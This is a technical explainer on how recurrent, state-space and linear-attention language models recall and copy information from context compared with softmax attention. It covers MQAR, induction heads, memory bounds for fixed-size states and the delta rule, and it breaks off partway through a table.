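# How recurrent and state-space models recall information from context, compared with attention

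## The recall task, attention's solution and the fixed-size state

Language models are neural networks that predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text from the tokens before it. The network first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every prediction depends partly on patterns learned from the training data and partly on the text at hand. For example, if an article mentions "Tim Rice" once on its first page, a good model should be able to complete "Tim" with "Rice" three pages later. How a network makes the earlier text available depends on its architecture.

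The Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, recalls information with attention, an operation that compares the current token with all earlier ones and draws information from those that match. Recurrent models instead carry a fixed-size block of numbers, the recurrent state, from token to token and update it at each step, so anything they use later must fit into that block. State-space models (SSMs) are recurrent models whose state follows a linear rule: the new state is the old state multiplied by some numbers, plus a contribution from the new token. Gu and Dao (2023) presented a prominent SSM in *Mamba*; linear attention and DeltaNet are closely related. All of these recurrent models may be worse at recall than attention, but they need the same amount of computation per token however long the text gets, whereas attention needs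 more with every token.

### Associative recall, copying and MQAR

Associative recall means returning the value that followed a key earlier in the context when the key appears again. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3

The letters are keys, the digits are values, and the last C is the query. In such tests the experimenter draws the pairs at random, so a model can learn the procedure in training but can't memorize the answer. A model that stored only the four digits, without their letters, would be right one time in four.

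Copying is the task of reproducing an earlier string token by token. It resembles a chain of recalls, because each token the model has just produced can serve as the key for the next one. But when a token occurs twice in the string, that token alone no longer determines what comes next, so the model has to match a longer stretch or keep track of its place.

Both tasks are older than the Transformer. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) used them in *Neural Turing Machines* to test a network with a separate memory matrix against the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates that control what its state keeps. After training on strings of up to 20 vectors, the network with the memory matrix could copy strings several times longer with few mistakes, while the LSTM got worse quickly beyond 20. In their version of recall, the query was a whole item from a list and the answer was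 the next item. The network with the memory matrix came close to zero error within about 30,000 training sequences, which the LSTM had not done after a million.

Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) gave the task nearly its present form in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, with strings such as c9k8j3f1??c, where the right answer is 9. An LSTM's error rate was 60.81% with 20 recurrent units, 1.85% with 50 and zero with 100. They then gave a plain recurrent network a second, fast-changing weight matrix that keeps a decaying trace of every step. With 20 units, this network's error rate was 1.81%. A network with H units has H numbers in its hidden vector but H² in its fast matrix, so it has far more memory for the same number of units.

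In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used the task to guide the design of state-space models. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of ten. S4D, an earlier state-space model, reached 86.0% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing and 100% for attention. They attributed the gap to S4D's inability to remember a token that follows a particular event or to compare tokens at different positions. They built a layer called H3 to do both, and it scored 99.8%.

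Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found in *Zoology* that the alternatives still lagged behind attention on real text, although they had seemed to catch up on the earlier evidence. They trained 17 language models on the Pile, a large text collection, some with attention and the others mostly with gated convolutions, which combine long filters over the sequence with entry-by-entry multiplication (H3 belongs to this family). They then singled out the tokens that complete a two-token sequence that had already occurred in the same text and was rare in the training data. These made up 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap to attention. An attention model with 70 million parameters predicted these tokens better than a gated convolution with 1.4 billion. The measure is rough because it catches only literal repeats and misses recall through a synonym or a paraphrase.

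The synthetic test had been too easy because it contained one query, always in the same place, and fewer than 50 different symbols. Arora and colleagues replaced it with multi-query associative recall (MQAR), in which the model sees many random key-value pairs and then has to give the values for several of the keys. For every position i, the model must check whether some earlier position j holds the same token and, if so, output the token at position j + 1. After A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, the queries A, C, F, E and B should yield 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. With a vocabulary of 8,192 and sequences of 64 to 512 tokens, two-layer attention models solved the task at every length with vectors of only 64 entries. Gated convolutions passed 90% accuracy only when their vectors had at least as many entries as the sequence had tokens.

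MQAR has since become the usual test. *Rodimus* (2024) left ordinary Transformers out of its comparison because they score perfectly. *Memory by Design* (2026) still used the *Zoology* generator with the same vocabulary, on sequences with 4 to 64 pairs.

### Queries, keys and values

The words "key" and "value" have different meanings in the recall task and in attention. In the recall task, keys and values are tokens, such as C and 3. In an attention layer, every token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The layer computes each one by multiplying the token's vector by a separate learned matrix. The query vector encodes what the current position should match, the key vector encodes what another position can be matched on, and the value vector holds the content that the layer passes on if the query and key match.

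To measure agreement, the layer takes the dot product of query and key: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a large number when they point in a similar direction. For the token at position i, a language model computes

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\!\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

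where q, k and v are the query, key and value vectors and d is the number of entries in a key. The fraction on the right is the softmax. It turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the average of the value vectors under these weights. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, which would push the softmax into a region where training barely moves it. They write the same operation for all positions at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

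The exponential function concentrates the weight on positions with high scores. Suppose that, at the last token of the nine-token example, one position has a score of 8 after scaling and the other eight have a score of 0. The matching position receives e⁸/(e⁸ + 8), or 99.7% of the weight, so the output is almost exactly its value vector. With 100 positions instead of nine, it would still receive about 97%. The other stored tokens contribute little error as long as their scores stay well below the matching token's score.

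A layer usually runs several such operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The original Transformer had eight per layer. Attention in this bare form ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of numbers encoding each token's position to that token's vector.

### The induction circuit

One layer of attention has trouble with the worked example. At the final C, the query vector is computed from the token C (and its position). It matches the first C, whose value vector can only provide C again. The answer is the 3 that follows, but its key vector is computed from the token 3 and contains no information about C. For the query to find the 3, the vector at the 3 must first contain the information that the previous token was C.

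Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out how small Transformers manage this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, where they took apart models that consist of nothing but attention layers. The solution uses two heads in successive layers. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from every token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
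|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | 2 | C | 3 | F | 9 | D | 1 | C |
| Written by the previous-token head | – | A | 2 | C | 3 | F | 9 | D | 1 |

In the second layer, the induction head computes its key vectors from the bottom row and its query vectors from the tokens themselves. The query at position 9 encodes C, and only the key at position 4 matches it, so nearly all the weight goes there. Position 3 also holds the token C, but its key encodes 2, so it receives almost no weight. The value vector at position 4 carries the token 3, and the head uses it to raise the model's score for 3 as the next token.

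Elhage and colleagues found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers. The heads also worked on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words tend to follow which could not have helped. Some heads match more than one preceding token, which helps where a key occurs several times. In models whose token vectors contain position information, a second algorithm that calculates with positions can produce the same behaviour, so even among Transformers, the behaviour alone does not show which mechanism produced it.

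In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) went on to larger models and defined an induction head by its behavior on a random repeated sequence. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the probability of that token (copying). They chose this definition because weights are much harder to interpret in large models that also contain other kinds of layer. They rate their evidence that these heads contribute to in-context learning as strong and causal for small models, but weaker and partly correlational for large ones.

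### A growing cache and a fixed state

A Transformer that generates text stores the key and value vectors of every past token in a KV cache. With the dimensions of the original Transformer (eight heads, 64 numbers for each key and each value), one layer adds 1,024 numbers per token, or about a million after a thousand tokens. A recurrent layer with a state of 8,192 numbers keeps that size however many tokens it reads, so the Transformer layer's cache is larger from the ninth token on. These counts don't measure how much information each number can hold, which proofs about memory limits address.

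The two memories also differ in when selection happens. As Gu and Dao put it, attention does not compress the context. When the query C arrives, the vectors for A, 2, F, 9 and the rest are still there, each in its own slot, and the softmax picks out the one that matters. A recurrent model has to write to its state before the query arrives. By the time C returns, the four pairs exist only as contributions to one shared block of numbers, and reading out the 3 may bring along parts of the 2, the 9 and the 1. This distortion of a retrieved value by other stored pairs is called interference. Keeping separate slots makes attention's total computation grow quadratically with the length of the text and, in practice, limits the window of text it can handle.

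MQAR is close to the worst case for a fixed-size state. The pairs are random and any of them may be queried, so the model can't safely discard any. *Rodimus* found that recurrent models, including Mamba, recall reliably on this test only when the state is large enough for the material. Ordinary text should be easier because much of it never matters again, and Gu and Dao built Mamba on the idea that a model can learn what to keep. The *Zoology* results on the Pile suggest that real text still requires a good deal of exact recall, though that comparison did not include Mamba.

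### The parts of a recurrent block

A modern recurrent layer surrounds its state with several smaller components, and four of them could help with recall.

In earlier SSMs, the numbers that multiply the old state and scale the new input are fixed after training, so they are the same for every token. Mamba computes most of them from the current token (its equations appear with the description of its circuit). This lets the layer write strongly to its state at a token worth keeping and hardly at all at filler, and make what it reads out depend on the query. Gu and Dao motivate the change with a copying task in which the tokens to remember are scattered at random among irrelevant ones, a pattern that fixed filters handle badly.

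A layer forgets when it multiplies its old state by a factor smaller than one. A constant factor weakens all stored items at the same rate, whether or not they are still needed. Ba and colleagues used a decay rate of 0.95 per step for their fast matrix, which leaves a stored item with about 36% of its strength after 20 steps. A factor that depends on the input could stay near one during filler and drop when a stored key gets a new value.

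A gate multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and at least one of them depends on the current token. In recall, a gate could compare the state with the query by letting through only the parts of the state that match the query.

The short convolution is a small filter that mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens just before it. In Mamba it spans four tokens by default. At the position of the 3, it can bring in the C, which is the information that the previous-token head supplies in a Transformer. As support, Arora, Rathi and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues' finding that a Transformer with a single attention layer can learn induction if it also has a convolution of length two. Current designs still use short convolutions. For example, one of the recurrent layers in *Memory by Design* applies convolutions of length four to its queries, keys and values. The version used on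 MQAR has no output gate, but the language-model versions do.

Fu and colleagues show how such parts could perform recall within a single H3 layer. For the pair C 3, a small SSM first shifts its contents by one place per token, so it outputs the previous token. A multiplication then lets the 3 through only because the token before it was C. A second SSM stores the 3 and emits it at every later step, and a final multiplication blocks this output until the current token is C. They construct weights that solve the task, which proves that a solution exists but not that training would find this one. In their scheme, each additional key also needs its own space in the state.

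### Binding and retrieval

H3's scheme and the induction circuit share almost no components, but both work in two steps. A binding step joins a key to its value, and a later retrieval step uses the query to fetch that value. In the Transformer, the previous-token head binds at the position of the 3, and the induction head retrieves at the final C. In H3, the shifting SSM and the first multiplication bind, and the last multiplication retrieves. The term "binding" also has a history outside machine learning. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that neural networks could not bind variables, meaning assign a particular item to a particular role, and Graves and colleagues offered their memory matrix partly as a reply.

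Recall can work without binding items in advance. Graves and colleagues found that their network solved the task by writing the items into successive memory locations, finding the query item by its content, and reading the answer from the next location. The items were linked only by their order, and the network used that link only after the query arrived. This works if the memory has separate slots in a known order, as in an attention cache, but not if it is a single block of superimposed numbers.

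Researchers use "induction" in two senses. In the strict sense, it means the two-layer attention circuit of Elhage and Olsson, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed. Arora, Rathi and colleagues also use it more broadly, for any mechanism with separate binding and retrieval steps, whichever components carry them out. In the broad sense, a recurrent model can perform induction without attention, and two models that both perform it may share no operations. This sense is much easier to satisfy, so knowing that a model performs induction in this sense reveals little about its mechanism without knowing where the two steps take place.

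For each architecture, we therefore have to ask at which token and in which component binding and retrieval each happen. We can't tell from accuracy on MQAR, because a model that joins C to 3 as soon as it reads the 3 gives the same answer as one that connects them only at the final C.

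## Copying a string: what a fixed-size state can hold

A recurrent model's fixed-size state limits how much it can recall, whichever component does the binding, and simple counting gives the limit. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) works out this limit for a copying task in which the model reads a random string followed by a marker, then has to reproduce the string exactly.

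### Counting the states

A state that takes up b bits of memory has at most 2ᵇ different values. Once the model has read the marker, the state determines everything the model outputs. The model computes the first token from the state, updates the state with that token, computes the second, and so on, without reading the original string again. Each value of the state therefore leads to exactly one output string. If two different strings leave the model in the same state, it produces the same copy for both, so at least one copy is wrong.

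An alphabet of D tokens allows Dᴸ strings of length L, and the model can copy at most 2ᵇ of them. If all strings are equally likely,

$$P(\text{exact copy})\le\frac{2^{b}}{D^{L}}$$

For example, there are 16 four-letter strings that use only a and b. A three-bit state has eight values, so a model with that state copies at most half of the strings correctly. Copying every string of length L over an alphabet of D letters takes L·log₂D bits, which is four here, and each missing bit halves the best possible success rate. A model that is ten bits short copies at most 1 in 1,024 strings correctly. Jelassi and colleagues' bound holds for any number of parameters and any amount of computation per token, so a larger network with the same state has the same limit.

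A random token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits. A string of 4,096 such tokens carries about 61,000 bits, which would fill about 1,900 32-bit numbers. A state of 8,192 32-bit numbers has 262,144 bits and could hold at most about 17,500 random tokens.

### The same limit for recall

In associative recall, the model outputs only one value at a time, but any key may be queried, so the state has to hold all the values. With 32 pairs and 4,096 possible values, each value takes 12 bits and the state needs 384 bits, which would fit in twelve 32-bit numbers.

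Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, proved a general version of this for any model with a fixed-size state. Let S be the number of entries in the state, p the number of bits per entry, F the number of pairs, V the size of the vocabulary (half of it keys, half values) and δ the probability of error. Then

$$p\,S\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,F\,\log_2\frac{V}{2}-1$$

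If we save the state after the last pair and run the model from that copy once for each key, the answers together give the full list of values, so the state must have contained nearly all of the list. For 32 pairs, a vocabulary of 8,192 and an error probability of 5%, the state must hold at least about 364 bits.

Koren and colleagues define δ as the probability of getting any part of the list wrong. If δ is instead the error rate on a single query, which is what experiments usually measure, the same reasoning has to be applied to each value separately. This subtracts up to one bit per pair, whereas the formula above subtracts one bit in total. At a fixed precision, the minimum number of state entries still grows in proportion to the number of pairs times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The bound also covers the full Mamba model, including its gates and nonlinearities, because the proof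 doesn't depend on how the state changes from token to token.

In Arora and colleagues' *Zoology* tests, gated convolutions also needed more width as sequences got longer, but the counting argument doesn't fully explain this. A convolution's memory isn't necessarily fixed in size, because a filter that spans the whole text needs all earlier inputs unless it can be rewritten as a small recurrence, as in H3. A model that keeps all its inputs may still need the extra width to find the right item among them.

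### How a two-layer Transformer copies

Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a two-layer Transformer can copy very long random strings. Their construction extends the induction circuit to match the last n tokens instead of just one. The table shows how this works for n = 2 and the string c a b a d.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | c | a | b | a | d |
| Two tokens before it | – | – | c a | a b | b a |

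Suppose the model has already produced c a b a. Matching only the last token, a, would give two candidates, the b at position 3 and the d at position 5. The last two tokens, b a, occur only in the last column, so the next token is d.

The first layer produces the bottom row. Each of its heads attends only to the most recent tokens, one token for the first head, two for the second and so on. Jelassi and colleagues call this masking Hard-ALiBi. The query and key vectors in these heads are all zero, so each head weights the tokens in its window equally and outputs their average. The feed-forward part of the layer can then separate the tokens by subtraction. For example, three times the average of the last three tokens minus twice the average of the last two leaves the token two places back. Each position then has a key vector made of the n tokens before it and a query vector made of the n most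 recent tokens, including its own.

The second layer needs only one head. Each token vector has length one, so when all n tokens agree, the dot product of query and key is n. When at least one differs, the score is lower by a small but fixed margin. Multiplying all scores by a large enough constant widens the margin until the softmax puts nearly all the weight on the full match. Until the model has produced n tokens of the copy, the construction instead matches positions by number, counted from the start marker in the original and from the copy marker in the output.

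The construction fails when the same n tokens occur twice with different continuations. In c a b c a d, the pair c a precedes both b and d, so the head gives both positions equal weight and returns a mixture of the two tokens. For a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of D, the probability of such a repeat is less than L²/Dⁿ. With 26 letters and n = 5, this bound is under 1% for 300 tokens and about 8% for 1,000. Matching one more token divides the bound by 26.

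The theorem allows strings of up to Dⁿ tokens, but a random string of that length almost certainly contains repeats, so the guarantee almost never applies. It is useful up to roughly the square root of that length, about 3,400 tokens in the example. The useful length grows exponentially with n, while the width of the network grows in proportion to n·log D. Ordinary text may need a larger n than random strings do because it repeats names and stock phrases.

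The counting argument also applies to the Transformer. Its parameter count stays small, but its cache of keys and values grows with the string, so it always has enough bits. Jelassi and colleagues point out that the cache in their construction is as small as copying allows, up to logarithmic factors.

### Small models trained to copy

To see whether training finds such weights, Jelassi and colleagues trained a Transformer and a Mamba model, each with about 160 million parameters, to copy random strings of letters. They added an LSTM with 40 million parameters, the largest they could train. They counted a copy as correct only if every token was right.

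On strings of up to 300 tokens, Mamba needed about 100 times as many training examples as the Transformer, and the LSTM didn't learn the task at all. On strings of up to 30 tokens, Mamba needed about ten times as many examples as the Transformer, and the LSTM needed about 100 times as many.

In another experiment, all models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens until they copied them perfectly, and were then tested on strings of up to 1,000 tokens. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer than those in training. The Transformers' accuracy declined gradually, at a rate that depended on how they encoded position. A Transformer with the Hard-ALiBi heads from the proof remained almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens.

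To test whether this version matches the last few tokens, the researchers gave it strings in which a stretch of tokens occurred twice. Duplicates of up to four tokens made little difference, but accuracy fell once the duplicates were five tokens or longer. On strings of different lengths, the model also performed about as well as an ideal procedure that always matches five tokens. The best model had six masked heads, the number the construction requires for n = 5. These results suggest that training found something close to the constructed algorithm. But the evidence comes from the model's errors, not its attention heads, so a different algorithm with the same weakness would also fit the results.

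The counting argument can't explain Mamba's failure, because its state was far larger than the task required. The model had 24 layers with a width of 1,024 and a state dimension of 32. With Mamba's usual twofold expansion of the width, that gives about 1.6 million numbers. A string of 1,000 tokens from an alphabet of about 30 carries less than 5,000 bits. Even with one usable bit per number, the state could hold about 300 times that much. But the model did not learn a way of using its state that worked for longer strings. Jelassi and colleagues say that a recurrent model may not learn to store a context that would fit into its state.

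*Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) reports recall experiments on small models with gated linear attention. The median state dimension needed for 90% accuracy was 8 for eight pairs, 32 for 16 and 64 for 24. Going from eight pairs to 24 therefore required eight times as much state, although the theoretical minimum for a fixed vocabulary only triples. For 16 pairs, the necessary dimension ranged from 16 to 64 across training runs with different random starting weights, so some of the requirement reflects how well training went.

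In another test by Jelassi and colleagues, recurrent models did much better when they knew what to look for before reading the string. The models had to find a short sequence of tokens, the query, in a string and return the tokens after it. They were trained on strings of up to 30 tokens and tested on longer ones. When the query came after the string, Mamba and the LSTM did poorly beyond the training length, while Transformers lost little up to 100 tokens. When the query came first, the recurrent models handled the longer strings perfectly and even beat two of the Transformer variants. A model that sees the query first can keep it in its state and ignore everything that doesn't match, which takes little memory.

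### Pretrained models from 2024

Jelassi and colleagues compared language models trained on ordinary text, using Pythia Transformers with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Mamba models of similar sizes. Both families were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer, and the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting the text. Any difference in recall is therefore unlikely to come from Mamba being a weaker language model overall.

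The first task was to look up one person's number in a prompt that contained a list of random names and phone numbers and two worked examples. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model beat the largest Mamba model, which had about seven times as many parameters. Seventy random ten-digit numbers carry about 2,300 bits, which is again a small amount for models of this size.

They also tested copying, with passages from a collection of web text. The prompt contained the passage twice and then its first word, and the model had to continue with the rest. Again, the smallest Pythia did much better than the largest Mamba. Both families did worse when the words were shuffled, but Mamba's performance dropped more. The largest Mamba failed on every shuffled passage of 300 tokens.

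The shuffling experiment matters because the counting argument assumes random strings. Natural text is predictable, so an ideal encoding needs fewer bits. If a model could narrow down each next token to the equivalent of ten equally likely options, each token would need about 3.3 bits, and 4,096 tokens would need 13,600 bits instead of 61,000. Mamba's larger loss on shuffled text is consistent with it relying on this kind of compression. But shuffled text is also unlike anything in the training data, which may hurt a model's performance for other reasons.

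Mamba also fell behind on a task closer to ordinary use, answering questions about paragraphs. The 2.8-billion-parameter models of both families performed about equally well on short paragraphs, but Mamba's answers got worse faster as the paragraphs grew longer. This test used only 50 questions per length.

These comparisons date from 2024 and cover early Mamba models, so they don't settle how well current recurrent models recall. There is less newer evidence for pretrained models, but it is similar. Koren and colleagues tested Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, without fine-tuning, and found that accuracy fell at every model size as they added pairs. The model with the largest state kept the most accuracy. We can't tell from any of these tests whether a model fails because its state is too small or because it uses it poorly. Fine-tuning might change how well it uses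 it.

### Why writing out intermediate steps does not help

Language models often solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering, a technique called chain of thought. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) proved in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* that writing out these steps can't make up for a recurrent model's small state.

They considered four tasks on a text of n tokens: returning the token at a given position, associative recall, recall with a key of several tokens, and deciding whether a token occurs more than a given number of times. A Transformer of constant size can solve all four. A recurrent model whose memory grows more slowly than n fails at each task once the text is long enough, however many intermediate steps it writes. They also count Transformers that keep only a limited cache as recurrent models.

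The proof imagines that Alice has the text and Bob has the question. Alice runs the model over the text and sends Bob only the final state. Bob feeds the question into the model, lets it write any number of intermediate steps, and reads off the answer. Those steps are generated from only the state and the question, so they add no information about the text. Alice doesn't know what Bob will ask, so the state she sends has to contain enough information to answer any possible question, which takes a number of bits proportional to n. Unlike the copying proof, which relied on a long output, this argument works even if the answer is a single token.

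Chain of thought gives a recurrent model more computation. Wen and colleagues prove, under an assumption from complexity theory, that it lets models of constant size solve some problems they otherwise couldn't. Zhang makes a similar distinction for Transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, where written tokens count as memory if the model can reread them, while extra passes over a small state only add computation. A Transformer can attend to the tokens it has written at any later point, but a recurrent model has to fit their content into the same state as everything else.

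The limit also affects problems that don't look like recall. Wen and colleagues show this with the problem of deciding whether a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects any two nodes. In their proof, the graph has two hubs, every other node connects to one of them, and a final edge connects two of these other nodes. If the two nodes belong to different hubs, the edge joins the halves into a tree. If they belong to the same hub, the edge creates a loop and the halves stay separate. To answer correctly for any final edge, the model must store which hub each node belongs to, which takes about one bit per node.

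### Retrieval from outside and a single attention layer

Wen and colleagues prove that two repairs for this bottleneck work in principle. One is to let the model search its context with an outside tool. The model writes a search pattern, and a program finds the first match in the earlier text and appends the result to the context. For recall, the pattern is the key followed by a placeholder for the next token. With this tool and chain of thought, a simple recurrent model whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the text length can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

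A search tool that only performs associative recall would not be enough to return the token at a given position. If every second token is the same symbol, looking up that symbol always gives the same result, and looking up any other token gives only the symbol. Wen and colleagues used regular expressions, a standard notation for search patterns, because these can also count positions. They note that the method isn't immediately practical because no training data exist for this kind of search.

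The other fix is to add one Transformer layer after the recurrent layers. This is enough to solve all four lookup tasks without intermediate steps, and with chain of thought it gives the model the same general computing power as the search tool does. In recall, the recurrent layers can bind each value to its key, since remembering the previous token takes very little memory, and the attention layer can then retrieve the value. The added layer needs a cache that grows with the text, so the hybrid model no longer runs on a fixed amount of memory.

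Wen and colleagues tested both repairs on the tree problem, using small models of 0.5 to 2 million parameters and graphs of 16, 32 and 64 nodes. Without chain of thought, neither Mamba nor a Transformer learned the task. Chain of thought improved both, but Mamba's accuracy fell quickly as the graphs grew. With retrieval, all models were almost perfect. Mamba with one additional Transformer layer performed about as well as the Transformer.

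They then tested three models on questions that require combining two Wikipedia paragraphs. One was a Transformer with 1.3 billion parameters. The others were a Mamba model and a hybrid with only four attention layers, both about the same size as the Transformer and distilled from it (trained to imitate it) by other researchers. To start from equal performance, they kept the 350 questions that all three models answered correctly when given just the two relevant paragraphs. As they mixed in up to six irrelevant paragraphs in random order, all three models got worse, Mamba the most. The hybrid did significantly better than Mamba. When the relevant paragraphs always came last, adding irrelevant ones before them made little difference to any model, so the length of the text alone doesn't explain Mamba's losses.

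## Linear attention: storing key-value pairs in a matrix

The counting argument limits what any fixed-size state can hold, but it doesn't show how a particular recurrent model writes to its state and reads from it. Linear attention is the easiest case to follow because its state is a matrix, with one operation for writing and another for reading.

### Dropping the softmax

If we remove the softmax from the attention formula, the dot products themselves become the weights, and the output at position t is

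$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{j\le t}(k_j\cdot q_t)\,v_j=\Big(\sum_{j\le t}v_jk_j^{\top}\Big)q_t=S_t\,q_t$$

The second step only moves the brackets. The term v kᵀ is an outer product, a matrix that contains every entry of v multiplied by every entry of k. The sum in brackets doesn't involve the query, so the layer can build it up before the query arrives by adding one outer product per token:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top}$$

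If each key and value has 64 entries, S always has 4,096 entries. Ordinary attention can't use this shortcut because it takes the exponential of each score, which requires the query and the individual keys.

The layer binds a key to a value by adding their outer product to the matrix, and it retrieves the value by multiplying the matrix by the query. For the pair C 3, the layer writes at the token 3, where a short convolution can bring the preceding C into the key vector. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) apply a convolution of width four to the queries, keys and values of every model they test, which lets a single layer solve MQAR.

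Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced linear attention in 2020. They kept the softmax's normalization and passed keys and queries through a function φ before taking the dot product. The choice of φ determines how closely the result resembles ordinary attention. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, note that the exponential of a dot product can be written as a dot product of vectors with infinitely many entries. Apart from the normalization, softmax attention is therefore linear attention with an infinitely large state.

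The idea is older than the Transformer. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that linear attention is equivalent, apart from normalization, to a design Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. In that design, a slow network, whose weights stay fixed after training, changes the weights of a second, fast network at every step by adding outer products. In linear attention, the learned matrices that produce keys and values act as the slow network, and S holds the fast weights. The fast matrix that Ba and colleagues added to their recurrent network works the same way, with a constant decay. Smolensky used outer products for variable binding in 1990, with a "role" in place of the key and a "filler" in place of the value.

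### Reading a recurrence as attention

The derivation also works in reverse. A state-space model updates its state by the rule hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and outputs yₜ = Cₜhₜ, where x is the input to the layer. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, substituted the rule into itself repeatedly, which turns the output into a weighted sum over all earlier inputs:

$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}\tilde\alpha_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad \tilde\alpha_{ij}=C_i\,(A_iA_{i-1}\cdots A_{j+1})\,B_j$$

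Mamba computes the factor B from the token at position j and the factor C from the token at position i, so B works like a key and C like a query. The product that sits between them, which has no counterpart in softmax attention, describes how much of the input remains after the steps from j to i.

Dao and Gu designed Mamba-2 to make this correspondence especially simple. Each head multiplies its whole state by one number a between 0 and 1 at each step, so the weight on an earlier token is the query-key dot product times every a applied since that token. They call the correspondence state-space duality and use it to speed up training, because graphics processors compute the attention-like form more efficiently over short stretches.

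This equivalence is exact, but it reveals little about what a trained model has learned, because it holds for any weights, including those of an untrained model that recalls nothing. It also holds outside sequence models. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) applies the same rewriting to ordinary linear layers, whose outputs can then be written as attention over the training examples.

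The recurrence also doesn't produce the same weights as softmax attention. Suppose a text contains 100 pairs and then asks for each key once. For perfect recall in a single head, each query should put all its weight on a different earlier position, which gives a 100-by-100 block of weights with a single 1 in each row and column. The rank of this block, the number of linearly independent rows, is 100. Dao and Gu show that the rank of any such block in a state-space model is at most the state dimension N, which in a linear attention head is the number of entries in a key.

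Softmax attention avoids this limit because it exponentiates each score separately, which can raise the rank. In principle, even keys with two entries are enough. If we space 100 unit vectors evenly around a circle, each has its largest dot product with itself, and a large enough scaling factor makes the softmax put nearly all its weight on that vector. Dao and Gu say in a footnote that their equivalence covers only certain kinds of attention.

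Ali and colleagues plotted the implicit weights of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model beside the attention weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The two looked similar, and in both models the links between distant tokens appeared in the deeper layers. But the Mamba plots use absolute values, so they don't show which weights are negative. A negative weight subtracts a value, which a softmax weight can't do. Mamba's inputs have also passed through the short convolution before they are weighted, so a large weight on the 3 doesn't show where the model joined it to the C. Ali and colleagues acknowledge the objection that attention weights are not explanations, but say the maps have proved useful anyway.

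They also prove that one channel of Mamba's recurrent layer can express every function that a single attention head can. By the counting argument, this can't hold for long texts if the state's size and precision are fixed, so the theorem doesn't remove the limit on recall.

### Interference in numbers

The cost of adding all pairs into one matrix shows up with just two of them. Let k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, and their dot product is 0.6. After the layer has stored v₁ under k₁ and v₂ under k₂, a query equal to k₁ returns

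$$S\,k_1=(k_1\cdot k_1)\,v_1+(k_2\cdot k_1)\,v_2=v_1+0.6\,v_2$$

More than a third of the total weight falls on the wrong value. Scaling up the query doesn't help, because a query 20 times as long returns 20v₁ + 12v₂, which is the same mixture. Softmax attention, in contrast, turns scores of 20 and 12 into weights of 99.97% and 0.03%. Linear attention avoids interference completely only if the keys are orthogonal (their dot products are zero), and a d-dimensional space can contain at most d such keys.

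Schlag and colleagues measured this limit with keys of 64 entries and between 20 and 600 random pairs. Each pair was a single input, so the models didn't have to combine neighbouring tokens. Plain linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. A version of φ that lengthened the keys to 128, 256 or 384 entries raised the limit to about as many pairs as the keys had entries. Softmax attention did best, but it also had trouble converging fully beyond 500 pairs.

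They also addressed a second weakness of the plain sum, which has no way to replace a value. Their remedy was the delta rule, an error-correcting update that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. The layer first reads what the memory returns for the new key and then stores only the difference from the new value:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The strength β, between 0 and 1, depends on the current token. For a key of length one, β = 1 replaces the old value completely and β = 0.5 stores the average of old and new. (At β = 2, the erasing part becomes a reflection, which matters for state tracking.)

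In the example with β = 1, the memory returns 0.6v₁ for k₂ before the second write, so the layer writes v₂ − 0.6v₁ under k₂. The table shows the results after the second write and after a third write that assigns a new value v₃ to k₁.

| State of the memory | Query | Plain sum | Delta rule, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs stored | k₁ | v₁ + 0.6v₂ | 0.64v₁ + 0.6v₂ |
| Two pairs stored | k₂ | 0.6v₁ + v₂ | v₂ |
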